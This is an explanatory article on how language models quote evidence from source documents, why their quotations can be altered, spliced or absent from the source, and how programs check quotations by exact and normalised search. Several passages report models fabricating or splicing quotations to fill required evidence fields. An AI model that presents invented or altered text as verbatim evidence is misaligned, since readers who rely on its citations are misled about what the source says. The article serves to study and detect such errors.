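# Quoted evidence from language models: why quotations can be missing from the source, and how they are checked

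## What quoted evidence is and why it comes without positions

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do a growing share of routine reading. They sort patients' messages, check contracts against lists of requirements and answer doctors' questions from clinical guidelines. People who rely on the results usually want to see the basis for an answer, so they ask the model to include the words in the document that support it. Quoted evidence is text that a model presents as copied from a document to support an answer or a label.

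Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *PVminerLLM*, built a system of this kind for messages between patients and clinics. In their thirty-five-word sample message, a patient who wants a prescription for the drug flecainide sent to a pharmacy writes that "the pharmacist has try requesting it no success" and ends with "I don't have any pills". For every point of interest in a message, the model fills in three fields: a Code (one of eight broad categories), a Sub-code (one of 26 narrower ones) and a Span (the words of the message that justify the label). A sensible entry for the sample would pair the sub-code for access to health care with the words about the pharmacist. The model must copy the text exactly, including punctuation, capitals and spacing, and must reject any label whose words do not exist in the message. No field records where the words appear in the message.

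This kind of quotation is an offset-free citation, which means it contains only the quoted words, with no number or other pointer to their position in the source. Suppose the model tidied the patient's grammar and returned "the pharmacist has tried requesting it". This looks like a quotation and keeps the patient's meaning, but those words are not in the message, and a reader could not tell that from the answer alone. The rule about rejecting such words does not guarantee that they are rejected, because the model has to check its own quotations as it writes.

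People use this format when they want answers they can verify. Nayakanti, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdicts Without Annotated Evidence*, ask for a verdict on a contract and verbatim quotations, which must match the contract character for character. In *TenetBench* (2026), a model grades another model's answer against codes of professional ethics and cites a fragment of that answer when it finds a violation. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, formally define an annotation by a start index, an end index, a category and an optional reason, but they ask the models for a reason, the text of the passage and the category. A program works out the positions afterwards.

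### Three ways to point at a passage

The source text is the document as the model received it, and a span is any unbroken stretch of a text. A character offset is a character's position in the text, counting letters, spaces and punctuation. A start offset and an end offset together identify a span. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) represents a labelled span as a triple of start, end and label. In its example sentence, "Turing was born in London.", the word "London" runs from character 20 to character 25. By convention, the end offset is the position just after the last character, so the span is (20, 26, location), and "Turing" is (1, 7, person). Many programs count from 0 instead of 1, so it is easy to end up one character off.

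Semin and colleagues surveyed how researchers get language models to mark spans and sorted the methods into three strategies. In tagging, the model repeats the whole text with marks around the spans. In indexing, it gives the offsets of each span. In matching, it gives the words of each span, and a program searches the source text for them. An offset-free citation is the model's output in matching, whether or not anyone runs the search.

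| Strategy | What the model writes for the example | Output length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | `@@Turing##PER was born in @@London##LOC.` | *n* + 28*m* |
| Indexing | `1:7 = PER`, `20:26 = LOC` | 17*m* |
| Matching | `{"text": "Turing", "label": "PER"}`, `{"text": "London", "label": "LOC"}` | 13 + *m*(29 + *l*) |

In the last column, *n* is the length of the source text, *m* is the number of spans and *l* is their average length. The constants come from the output templates in Semin and colleagues' experiments, which used longer tags than the ones above. Other templates would change the constants but not how the output length grows. It grows with the length of the document for tagging, with the number of spans for indexing, and with the number of spans and the words in them for matching.

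The differences are modest for short texts. Sentences in the named-entity data average 112 characters and about two spans, for which the formulas give roughly 165 characters of output under tagging, 85 under matching and 32 under indexing. The differences are much larger for a contract of 50,000 characters. To mark three passages of 200 characters each, a model would write about 50,000 characters under tagging, 700 under matching and 51 under indexing. Under these formulas, matching produces less output than tagging unless the quotations cover nearly the whole document. Providers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, and writing takes time, so few people would choose to have a whole contract copied out to get three quotations.

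Language models are bad at indexing, which would otherwise seem the best option. It is the shortest, it distinguishes two passages with identical wording, and it leaves no room for invented words because a program cuts the span out of the source text.

### Why models are poor at offsets

Before a language model receives text, software cuts it into tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number. The model therefore does not receive the text as a row of characters. Most current models use a list of tokens built from how often strings of characters occur together. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates the consequence with a well-known failure. Until recently, models could not count the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as a few tokens rather than ten letters.

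To give the offset of "London" in the example sentence, a model has to work out the length of everything before it, including spaces, and arrive at 19. The patient's message requires a longer count, because "I don't have any pills" begins at character 162. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) shows that token counts for a given length of text vary a good deal with the kind of text and with the tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens. Counting tokens and applying the common rule of thumb of about four characters per token is therefore too rough to give an exact offset.

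A model that gives an offset is estimating it, with some basis. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) reports that the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a trained model carry some information about how long each token is. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied the inner workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it broke text into lines of fixed width, and found that it keeps a running character count by adding up token lengths. An estimate may be good enough for deciding whether the next word fits on a line, but a citation needs the exact number, possibly tens of thousands of characters into a document.

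Language models have trouble locating a letter even within a single word. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested seven models on finding the position of a given letter in strings of four to ten characters. On average, they located the letter's first occurrence correctly in 43.6% of cases and its last in 32.4%. GPT-4o did best, with 64.7% and 63.1%. Accuracy fell as the token containing the letter grew longer, which fits the idea that long tokens obscure the positions of their letters. But tokens do not explain every failure with characters. When the task was to count letters, how a word was split into tokens correlated only weakly with errors, and earlier studies of the question contradict one another. All seven models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the general pattern is more informative than the exact percentages.

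Researchers have found ways around the problem. One is to put each word's offset beside it in the input, so that the model only has to copy a number. Another, which *SiniticMTError* (2025) uses for marking translation errors, is to have the model tag a copy of the text and let a program compute the offsets from the tags. A third is to have the model quote the words and then search the text for them. According to Semin and colleagues, Hasanain and colleagues did this to locate propaganda techniques in news articles, after first asking for character offsets and finding them inaccurate.

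### How the three strategies compare

Semin and colleagues then tested the strategies against one another on four tasks:

- finding the names of people, organisations and places (7,523 examples in thirteen languages);
- finding grammatical errors in texts by learners of English (504 examples);
- finding errors in machine translations from English into nine languages (867 examples);
- a synthetic pattern lookup, in which the model has to find, say, every word followed by "dry" unless "house" comes before it, in about a hundred random English words (1,000 examples).

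They ran four open models five times each and averaged the results. The models were Qwen3-8B, Mistral-Small-24B, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-4-31B, where the number before "B" is the size in billions of parameters. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

The score is an F1 based on the character overlap between the spans the model marked and the gold spans, which are the spans that count as correct. Precision is the share of the marked characters that lie in a gold span, recall is the share of the gold characters that the model marked, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the gold span is "London" and the model marks "in London", six of the nine marked characters are correct and none are missing, so precision is 0.67, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. In the main version of the score, an overlap counts only if the label is also correct.

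| Strategy (F1 in %) | Llama-3.3-70B, names | GPT-5-mini, names | GPT-5-mini, grammar | GPT-5-mini, translation | GPT-5-mini, lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 82.8 | 74.3 | 37.4 | 12.2 | 73.0 |
| Indexing | 27.7 | 38.3 | 7.7 | 8.0 | 48.8 |
| Indexing, numbers in the input | 70.0 | 78.9 | 27.1 | 11.3 | 83.2 |
| Matching | 81.7 | 79.0 | 22.4 | 12.1 | 48.4 |

On names, Llama-3.3-70B scored 81.7 with matching and 82.8 with tagging, but only 27.7 with plain indexing. Adding numbers to the input raised the indexing score to 70.0. This is the best evidence that the model's difficulty was with counting, since the names to be found were the same in both conditions. Semin and colleagues suspect that the numbers interfere with the text's meaning, which may explain the remaining gap.

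Matching does much worse than tagging on grammatical errors, where the spans average four characters and a model may correct the mistakes as it copies them. It also does poorly on the lookup, because the same words recur and a search cannot determine which occurrence the model was quoting. When Semin and colleagues asked for the occurrence number as well, GPT-5-mini's score rose from 48.4 to 76.4. Quoted evidence from a contract or a guideline is usually a clause or a sentence long, so the result on names is probably more relevant, though none of the four tasks involves passages of that length.

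Reasoning before answering can improve a model's indexing, but not on every task. When Semin and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason at length, its indexing score rose from 19.1 to 69.8 on names but fell from 10.4 to 6.7 on grammatical errors. The model sometimes listed the characters of the input one at a time, and in some cases the list ran past the limit of 16,384 tokens before any answer appeared. None of the models in the comparison is among the strongest of late 2026, and those may well count better, but they would still be using computation on a count that a program does instantly and without error.

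Tagging does not always outperform matching. In *SEER*, Sampath, Aran and Mower Provost (2025) tested open models on finding the words in a sentence that express emotion, using both methods. Their best model, Qwen3-32B, reached an F1 of 0.673 with matching and 0.553 with tagging; Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.429 and 0.253. These results differ from those of Semin and colleagues partly because of the scoring. Sampath and colleagues gave a tagged answer zero if the model had altered the sentence at all, whereas the program of Semin and colleagues tolerated small slips and looked for the tagged words nearby. The difference also comes partly from which words the models marked. When a sentence contained an obvious emotion word, Llama-3.3-70B marked only that word in 26.6% of cases when tagging and 6.9% when matching.

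### What the missing position costs

Matching and indexing go wrong in different ways, and Semin and colleagues reproduce an example of each. Llama-3.3-70B had to find places in a sentence about the mayor of a French town. It answered "Saint-Gaudens" and labelled it a location. Any reader would accept that, but the dataset puts spaces around hyphens, so the source text reads "Saint - Gaudens" and an exact search for the model's answer finds nothing. Gemma-4-31B gave offsets for an error in a Czech translation, but the span starts in the middle of the word for "plane" and stops after the first letter of the word for "fly".

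Offsets that fall within the document always point to real text, though it may be the wrong text. A quotation may not appear in the document at all, so citing without offsets gives up the guarantee that the evidence exists. In exchange, the output is short and readable without any software, and models are fairly good at quoting. Errors are also easier to catch, because a search exposes a quotation that is missing from the source, whereas plausible offsets can be off by twelve with no visible sign of it. For long documents and models that cannot count reliably, this seems a reasonable trade, provided somebody runs the search. Restricting what the model can write inside the quotation marks can also restore the guarantee, as Semin and colleagues do with a method named LogitMatch.

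### Does it exist, is it the right passage, does it support the claim?

People who call a model's citations "accurate" can mean at least three things. They may mean that the quoted words appear in the source text, that a person asked to mark the evidence would have marked the same passage, or that the quoted words are enough to establish the claim in the model's answer.

A quotation can pass one of these tests and fail another, as the patient's message shows. Suppose a model reports that the patient has run out of flecainide and quotes "I don't have any pills". Those words are in the message, and an annotator might well have marked them too, but they do not establish the claim on their own because they do not name the drug. A reader has to go back to the message to find out which pills are meant. With "Saint-Gaudens", the model picked the passage a person would pick and labelled it correctly,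 and the quotation fails only because it does not exist in the source.

Each question also takes a different kind of work to answer. To check existence, a program needs only the quotation, the source text and a rule for how much difference in form to allow. To check agreement, somebody must first pay people to mark passages, and people differ about where a passage begins and ends. Checking support always takes reading and judgement. Existence has to be checked before agreement, because nobody can compare a quotation's position with a gold span until a program has found the quotation in the source text. Jarolím, Fajčík and Makaiová (2025), in *Can LLMs extract human-like fine-grained evidence for evidence-based fact-checking?*, had this problem when comparing the evidence that models select for Czech and Slovak claims with the choices of paid annotators. The models often failed to copy the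 evidence verbatim, which made those outputs invalid before agreement could be measured.

Checking that quotations appear in the source reveals little about whether they support the claims attached to them. In *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), fourteen models answered clinical questions with quotations from medical guidelines. One, claude-opus-5, attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them.

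The correctness of the model's answer is separate from these three and a poor proxy for any of them. Nayakanti and colleagues scored verdicts on contracts separately from the evidence for them. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 matched the recorded verdict in 80.8% of cases, and Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, did so in 74.7% before any training on the task. The evidence from both models had an F1 of 0.493 when compared with the passages that human annotators had marked.

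## How a copied quotation comes to differ from its source

A language model quotes a sentence by writing the words again, using the same process that produces the rest of its answer. It has no command like copy and paste, which duplicates the stored characters when a person copies a sentence from a contract into an email.

### One token at a time

At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Software turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token, adds it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. The patient in the previous section wrote "the pharmacist has try requesting it" in a message. Once a model has copied "the pharmacist has", the token for "try" gets a high score because it comes next in the message. But "tried" also gets a fairly high score, because English normally uses "tried" rather than "try" after "has", and no rule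 excludes it.

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures this competition. Its source margin, Δ, is the score of the token that comes next in the source minus the score of the highest-scoring alternative. If only those two tokens had any significant probability, the probability of a correct copy would be 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)). A margin of 6.9 would then give a probability of 0.999, 4.6 would give 0.99, and zero would give 0.5. In Qwen3-8B, most correctly copied tokens had a large margin, and the errors clustered around zero. While copying a long random key, the model changed "IPv" to "Ipv" where the margin was just below zero, but copied all the surrounding characters correctly.

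Zhang, Gao and colleagues ran every test at temperature zero, a setting at which the software always takes the token with the highest score, so random sampling did not cause these errors. If "tried" scores higher than "try" at that setting, the model will make the same mistake whenever it gets the same input, and repeating the request will not correct it.

A quotation can also end too early or too late, because the closing quotation mark is one of the tokens the model could produce next. When asked for a full laboratory procedure from a scientific article, the model stopped after the first sentence and left out the next one, about control cells. In other cases it continued past the end of the passage. These quotations are still verbatim, so a search will find them in the source text.

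### How the model finds its place

To give the right token a high score, the model must first locate it. Nearly all language models are transformers, in which components called attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues described induction heads, which make copying possible. Suppose a text contains "waxwing", split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", and another "w" appears later. An induction head at the later "w" attends to the token that followed the earlier one, "ax", and raises its score.

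In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that language models copy text by meaning as well as token by token. Copying by meaning uses attention heads they call concept heads, which attend to the end of the next word and copy the word as a unit. Models also rely heavily on these heads to translate words or supply synonyms. To separate the two kinds of copying, Feucht and colleagues disabled the 32 most important token-copying heads in Llama-2-7b and had it copy a sentence that begins "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines". The intact model copied the sentence perfectly, but with those heads disabled it wrote "I have reread my comments on his lines".

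The experiment gives a plausible reason why failed quotations read so well. When exact copying weakens, copying by meaning can still produce a fluent sentence, with no sign of the error for the reader to notice. However, the experiment disabled attention heads, which nobody does in ordinary use, and Llama-2-7b is an old, small model.

A model can also make copying errors by continuing from the wrong place in the source. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of copying a string. A model could keep track of position, so that the 40th token of the copy comes from the 40th token of the original. Or it could match context, by finding where the last few tokens of the copy occur in the original and writing whatever follows them there. Context matching breaks down when the same few tokens occur in several places.

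Wen and colleagues tested how well leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, copy strings made of two symbols and lists of repetitive measurements. Accuracy fell as the strings grew longer. In a separate test, they repeated a short block up to a length of 1,000 and then changed some symbols at random. The more of the repetition they left intact, the worse the models copied. They conclude that models mix the two methods, and the attention patterns of a small model trained on the task fit this conclusion. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy by position, so the weakness seems to come from what models learn in training rather than from a limit of their design.

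Ordinary prose repeats itself far less than the strings Wen and colleagues tested. Contracts are a possible exception, since a phrase such as "the Receiving Party shall not" may open a dozen clauses. A model that copies by matching context could start quoting one clause and finish with the words of another, though Wen and colleagues did not test contracts.

### What competes with the source

The tokens that compete with the source token come largely from training. A model learns to predict likely text, which works against copying an unlikely sentence exactly. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) notes that this training does not guarantee exact reproduction over long stretches. It adds that later training, which rewards helpful and concise answers, may push models towards summarising.

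Researchers have known for years that copying text exactly can conflict with a model's tendency to produce familiar wording. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models may do worse, includes a task in which the model must repeat an ungrammatical sentence exactly. In another, it must write a quote that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy" instead of the familiar "fonder".

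Memorised facts can override a document in the same way. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models false statements, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked about the same facts. Across six kinds of fact, the models gave the memorised answer about 24% of the time on average. Larger models did so more often, partly because they have memorised more facts that could conflict with the text. In Qwen3-14B, changing the wording of the question shifted the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. Every model followed the text more often when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens elaborated the false statement.

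That last result is reassuring for quotations, which usually come from coherent documents. But Fouilhé and colleagues tested answers to questions, and a model may behave differently when it has to quote. The riskiest case is probably a document that differs in one detail from a well-known text, such as an amended version of a standard contract clause.

### How small error rates add up

If a model copies each token correctly with probability *p*, it copies a quotation of *n* tokens exactly with probability *p*ⁿ. For one long sentence, *n* is roughly 50.

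| Chance of copying each token correctly | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |
| 0.999 | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |

If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, about one 50-token quotation in twenty contains an error. If an answer has ten 50-token quotations, the chance that all of them are correct is only 61%. For 99% of 50-token quotations to be correct, the model can make only about one error in 5,000 tokens.

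The calculation simplifies by assuming that errors are independent and that every token is equally hard to copy. According to *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), errors are correlated because the attention mechanism repeatedly processes tokens through the same fixed matrices. Correlation can make the simple formula too pessimistic. Suppose that half of a model's quotations come from clean text, which it copies with 0.9999 accuracy per token, and half from garbled text, which it copies with 0.9801 accuracy. The average accuracy is 0.99, for which the formula predicts that 61% of 50-token quotations will contain no errors. The actual share is 68%, because the errors are concentrated in the quotations from garbled text.

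*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replaces the single error rate with two. Of *n* tokens, *k* are key tokens with error rate *e*₁, and the rest have a much lower rate *e*₂, so the chance of a correct text is about (1 − *e*₁)ᵏ × (1 − *e*₂)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. In the paper, the key tokens are those that hold a long text together. In copying, they would be the hard tokens, which have a small source margin, such as typing errors and odd spacing. If a model gets hard tokens wrong 5% of the time and the others 0.01% of the time, it copies a 50-token quotation with two hard tokens correctly in 90% of cases, and a 200-token quotation with no hard tokens correctly in 98%. A long quotation from a well-edited guideline may therefore be more likely to be accurate than a short one from a patient's message.

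The best models do much better than 0.999 on clean text. In Zhang and colleagues' test on clinical guidelines, all 682 quotations from gemini-3.8-flash matched the source character for character. The quotations averaged 194 characters, so the model copied roughly 33,000 tokens without an error. The researchers describe their setting as close to the best case, because they wrote the questions from passages they knew were in the guidelines.

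### Kinds of absent quotation

A quotation is absent if the source text contains no verbatim copy of it. An altered quotation comes from an identifiable passage but changes the wording or form. A spliced quotation joins separate passages as though they were continuous. A fabricated quotation corresponds to no passage in the source. The table divides these three types further. The translation example in the table is constructed, and the others come from published cases.

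| What happened | Original text | Model's version |
|---|---|---|
| Tidied form (altered) | Saint - Gaudens | Saint-Gaudens |
| Changed word (altered) | my comments to his lines | my comments on his lines |
| Silent omission (altered) | I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments | I have reread my comments |
| Translation (altered) | pommes de terre | potatoes |
| Remembered text (altered or fabricated) | Mummy | Mommy |
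| Splice (spliced) | Two sentences from different parts of a news article | Both sentences, joined by an ellipsis |
| Invention (fabricated) | No such passage | A plausible sentence on the topic |

Language models can tidy a text even when told to copy it exactly. In *NER4all or Context is All You Need*, Hiltmann, Dröge and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark names in a 1921 travel guide to Berlin and told it to repeat the text exactly, adding only the marks. It still tended to correct apparent mistakes and change the hyphenation of names. Semin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which other models changed capital letters and even corrected false statements. A changed hyphen matters little to a historian looking for names, but such changes are more serious in a password, or in a witness statement whose errors are part of the evidence.

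Omissions can do more damage than changed words because the remaining words are all genuine and nothing marks the gap. Dropping the "unless" from a contract clause, for example, may reverse its effect. A model is most likely to translate a quotation instead of copying it when the document is in one language and the question in another. Feucht and colleagues found concept heads that carry meaning largely independent of language, which makes this error plausible, though their experiments did not involve quoting from documents.

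Text that a model reproduces from memory is the hardest to classify. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), researchers got a model to recite a book from memory and compared the output with a copy of the book. The model wrote "Mommy" where the copy had the British "Mummy", dropped an occasional line, and in one place used the wording of editions printed before 2004. The researchers had not given the model the book, so it was reciting rather than quoting. If a model were given one edition and reproduced the wording of another from memory, the result would be an altered quotation. If the document contained no corresponding passage, the quotation would be fabricated, even if the words were genuine text from another source. A reader who found those words online could wrongly conclude that they came from the document.

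The splice and the invention in the table both come from a project that its developer, Kim, describes in *How I Caught My LLM Fabricating Its Own Evidence*. The system extracts causal relations from news about trade and tariffs and stores each with a sentence from the article as evidence. The model would take two sentences from different parts of an article, put an ellipsis between them and present them as one quotation. Kim had to withdraw 122 documents because of such splices.

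These splices are difficult to judge because an ellipsis is a normal way to shorten a quotation. In their clinical test, Zhang and colleagues accept an ellipsis if the fragments occur in the cited section in their original order. That rule is reasonable for a shortened sentence, but it would also accept two unrelated sentences from the same section joined by an ellipsis.

### When the format demands a quotation

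Kim's model also invented evidence, partly because Kim had cut each article to its first few thousand characters to save space. When the sentence that supported a relation came after the cut, the model wrote a likely version of that sentence.

By the time a model writes a quotation, it has already named a relation, and the format requires a quotation to go with it. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the most likely continuation is a sentence that would support that relation. If the source contains such a sentence, copying it is the easiest way to continue, but the model has to fill the quotation field even if there is no such sentence. Some software enforces this requirement. In one variant of their experiments, Semin and colleagues used a setting that forces the output to contain every required field, but such a setting doesn't guarantee that the contents of those fields are true.

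The same pressure exists wherever a form asks for evidence for every label. For example, a reviewer may ask whether a contract limits liability and require a quotation either way. If the answer is no, there may be no sentence to quote, because the evidence is the absence of a clause.

When the source has no supporting passage, a model that is allowed to abstain can answer truthfully within the required format instead of inventing a quotation. The instructions can let it leave the field empty, write a fixed phrase such as "no supporting passage", or remove the label itself, as in *PVminerLLM*.

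But a model with permission to abstain may still invent a quotation, and it may abstain when the evidence is there. Permission also does not stop a model from tidying or changing the words of a passage that exists. Kim instead solved the problem by processing only complete articles and rejecting any relation whose quotation was not in the text, so that case does not show how much permission would have helped. A simple, direct test would be to delete the supporting sentence from a set of documents, run the model with and without permission to abstain, and count the invented quotations. The same test on the complete documents would show how often the model abstains needlessly.

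### Faults in the pipeline

Sometimes the model copies a quotation exactly, but a search for it in the source still fails. The fault is then in the pipeline, the programs that prepare the document, send it to the model and check the answer.

Many of these faults begin with PDF files, which often store the positions of characters on a page, so other software has to reconstruct the running text. If a line ends in "require-" and the next begins with "ment", one program may keep the hyphen and another may remove it, and a quotation from one version will not match the other. Removing every hyphen at the end of a line also damages words that are spelled with one, turning "Haute-Garonne" into "HauteGaronne". Even the "Saint - Gaudens" mismatch is partly a text-processing fault, since whoever prepared the dataset added the spaces that the model removed.

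Source texts made from scanned pages also contain recognition errors. The software that Hiltmann and colleagues used on the travel guide got 0.64% of characters wrong, which is a good result but still an average of more than one error per 200 characters. If a model corrects such an error, its quotation matches the printed book but not the source text, and a program that compares them will count the correction as an error.

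Converting a document to text can also hide a change. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) tested 15 transcription systems, including vision-language models, which take images as well as text and are replacing older text-recognition software. They altered about 5% of the characters in ordinary documents and rendered the pages clearly for the systems to transcribe. A model shown "prbolem" will often return "problem". When the letters of an English word were scrambled, olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for document conversion, restored the original spelling in 58.6% of cases, and the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B did so in 27.4%. Gemini-3-Flash and the traditional systems never did.

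Suppose such a model converts a scan of the patient's message to text and turns "has try" into "has tried". The language model then copies "has tried", and the search finds it in the converted text even though the patient never wrote it. Zhang and colleagues accepted a similar risk in their clinical test when they had GPT-4o transcribe the guidelines' tables and figures into text. A quotation from a transcribed table can match the transcription exactly and still differ from the published guideline.

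Escaped characters can keep a quotation from matching its source even when the wording is correct. Models often return quotations in JSON, which uses quotation marks to mark the start and end of a piece of text. A quotation mark inside the text therefore needs a backslash in front of it, so `the "Effective Date"` becomes `the \"Effective Date\"`. A checker that searches the source for the raw output will find no match, because the source doesn't contain the backslashes. Web pages cause a similar problem, because their code may contain `R&amp;D` where a reader sees "R&D".

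The most basic fault occurs when the checker reads a different text from the one the model received. A web page may have changed between the answer and the check, or two programs may have converted the same PDF differently. If the model received the whole article and the checker has only the first few thousand characters, a genuine quotation from the end will look fabricated. The pipeline has to save the exact text it sent to the model so that people can distinguish these faults from model errors. If a quotation appears in that text but not in the checker's version, the fault is probably in the pipeline. If only the original PDF survives, nobody can be sure which program changed the words.

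## Checking a quotation by exact search

A program can check whether a quotation appears in the source text by searching for it. The search is fast even for very large collections. Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, had a language model extract facts on roughly 410,000 species of plants and animals from Chinese encyclopaedia entries, with a quotation for nearly every fact. Searching for all 5.4 million quotations took about eleven minutes.

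A single exact search misses many genuine quotations, because one curly quotation mark or line break can prevent a match. A practical checker therefore searches more than once and allows a few more differences in form each time.

### The procedure

Suppose a medical guideline contains this line, in which "(4)" refers to an entry in the bibliography:

`Dosage. Adults with “stage 1” disease(4) should take 5–10 mg daily.`

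A model quotes it in JSON:

`"Adults with \"stage 1\" disease should take 5-10 mg daily"`

The check has six steps.

1. Isolate the quotation. The program decodes the JSON, which removes the outer quotation marks and the backslashes. The remaining string has 55 characters.
2. Fix the version of the source. The program loads the text that it saved when it called the model. It does not convert the PDF again or download the current web page.
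3. Search for the string as it stands. This fails, because the source has curly quotation marks, a reference marker and a longer dash.
4. Normalise both sides and search again. Normalisation removes differences of form before a comparison. Here the program changes capitals to lower case, straightens the quotation marks, turns every dash into a hyphen and deletes the reference marker. The source becomes `dosage. adults with "stage 1" disease should take 5-10 mg daily.` and the quotation now matches characters 9 to 63, which is the span (9, 64). If the model had replaced some words with an ellipsis, the program would search for the pieces on either side separately.
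5. Map the hit back to the original. The normalised source is three characters shorter, so its offsets no longer fit. The correct span in the original is (9, 67). A program that applied (9, 64) to the original would cut the passage off at "mg da".
6. Record the result. In this case it is "found after normalisation", with the span (9, 67). The other possible results are "found", "found with omissions" and "not found".

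Isolating a quotation is harder in running prose than in JSON. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well AI systems find errors in legal citations. They collected quotations from court documents by having a model extract only words inside quotation marks, which keeps a lawyer's paraphrase from counting as a failed quotation. A quotation may still contain marked changes. One in their data begins "[T]he parties' dispute", where the brackets show that the lawyer changed the first letter. A program has to allow for this, for instance by removing the brackets and ignoring case.

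Recording the result also matters because an agent may search for the same quotation again. In 8.2% of its runs, GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, found a quotation and then searched the same court opinion again in similar words. If the new wording produced no match, the agent could start treating a quotation it had already confirmed as uncertain.

### Searching the right text

Wang's figures show how much the result depends on the text searched. The system stored a fact only if its quotation occurred exactly in the encyclopaedia entry. All 5.4 million stored quotations should have passed the later search, but only 90.12% did.

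Wang says the later search missed some quotations because they came from a separate summary card it did not cover, and others because it ran on stored JSON, whose backslashes prevented some matches. The card can explain at most 246,041 of the 536,231 misses, so more than half must have another cause, such as the backslashes. A reader who didn't know how the two searches differed could easily mistake the misses for half a million invented quotations.

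The model and the checker may also receive different versions of the source from the start. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested models on questions about scientific papers. It gave the original PDF to models that can read PDFs, but checked their quotations against text that a program had extracted from the PDF. The extraction added spaces inside words and kept hyphens from line ends, so faithful quotations often failed an exact search. *ResearchQA* therefore normalises both the quotation and the extracted text and, if the search still fails, removes all spaces and searches once more. Giving the model the extracted text would remove the mismatch, but the model would lose the page layout.

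### Getting back to the original

The program must record where each normalised character came from so that it can map a match back to the original text. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Source-preserving alignment for robust evidence localization in scientific PDFS*, do this for quotations from chemistry papers. A PDF stores its text in many small pieces, so they record each normalised character's piece number and its offset within that piece. They use the normalised text only for comparison and leave the original unchanged.

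In the example from the guideline, each character of the normalised text needs only one number, its position in the original. The "y" of "daily" is character 63 in the normalised text and character 66 in the original, so the end offset is 67. When one character becomes two, as when the single printed character "ﬁ" becomes "f" and "i", both letters get the same number.

With this method, Liu, Yang and colleagues located about 92% of 18,580 quotations, while the ordinary search function of a PDF library located 43.6%. Part of the gain comes from approximate matching, which is used when the normalised search fails, but they found that normalisation contributed more when they switched off each part in turn. The mapping also keeps highlights accurate. Highlighting every piece of text that overlaps a quotation would have added an average of 63 characters that the model had not quoted.

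Once a program has the original span, it can show readers the source's words instead of the model's copy. This removes much of the risk in normalisation, because readers don't see any changes that the comparison ignored.

### The three-tier rule

The clinical test by Zhang and colleagues is a good example of a complete rule. Each citation names a section of a guideline and quotes from it, and the program searches only that section. A quotation passes if it meets one of three conditions:

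- Exact: it occurs in the section character for character.
- Normalised: it occurs in the section after the program has put both texts into a standard Unicode form and lower case, made quotation marks and dashes uniform, and reduced every run of spaces to one. The program also removes reference markers, list bullets and table markup. (Unicode is the standard that assigns numbers to characters. It allows "é" to be one character or an "e" followed by an accent, so the program has to choose one form.)
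- Elided: it contains an ellipsis, and the fragments on either side occur in the section in their original order. The program ignores fragments of fewer than ten characters, and at least two fragments must remain.

The rule makes a large difference for claude-haiku-4.5, a small model that produced 783 quotations. Of these, 44.8% matched exactly, 23.9% matched after normalisation and 0.3% matched with an ellipsis, for a total of 69.0%. An exact search alone would have rejected more than half of the quotations, and over two-fifths of those rejections would have been because of differences in form or an ellipsis.

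The matching rule can change which model scores higher. With exact matching alone, 55.8% of gpt-4.1-mini's quotations match, a higher share than for claude-haiku-4.5. With all three tiers, gpt-4.1-mini's share rises to 66.2% but is lower than claude-haiku-4.5's, because normalisation adds only 3.1 points and allowing ellipses adds 7.3. The rule hardly matters for the strongest models, since 99.5% of claude-opus-5's quotations match exactly.

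*GRACE* (Xu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule for a set of questions and answers about Canadian statutes. The model writing the answers often joined the opening words of a provision to the one subparagraph that applied, leaving out those in between. Lawyers also quote statutes this way, but a plain search would flag the result as fabricated. Xu and colleagues therefore accept a quotation if all its fragments occur in the statute. Zhang and colleagues also require the fragments to be in order, but the description in *GRACE* does not include this condition. Without it, a quotation could pass even if the model had attached the opening of one provision to a subparagraph of an earlier one.

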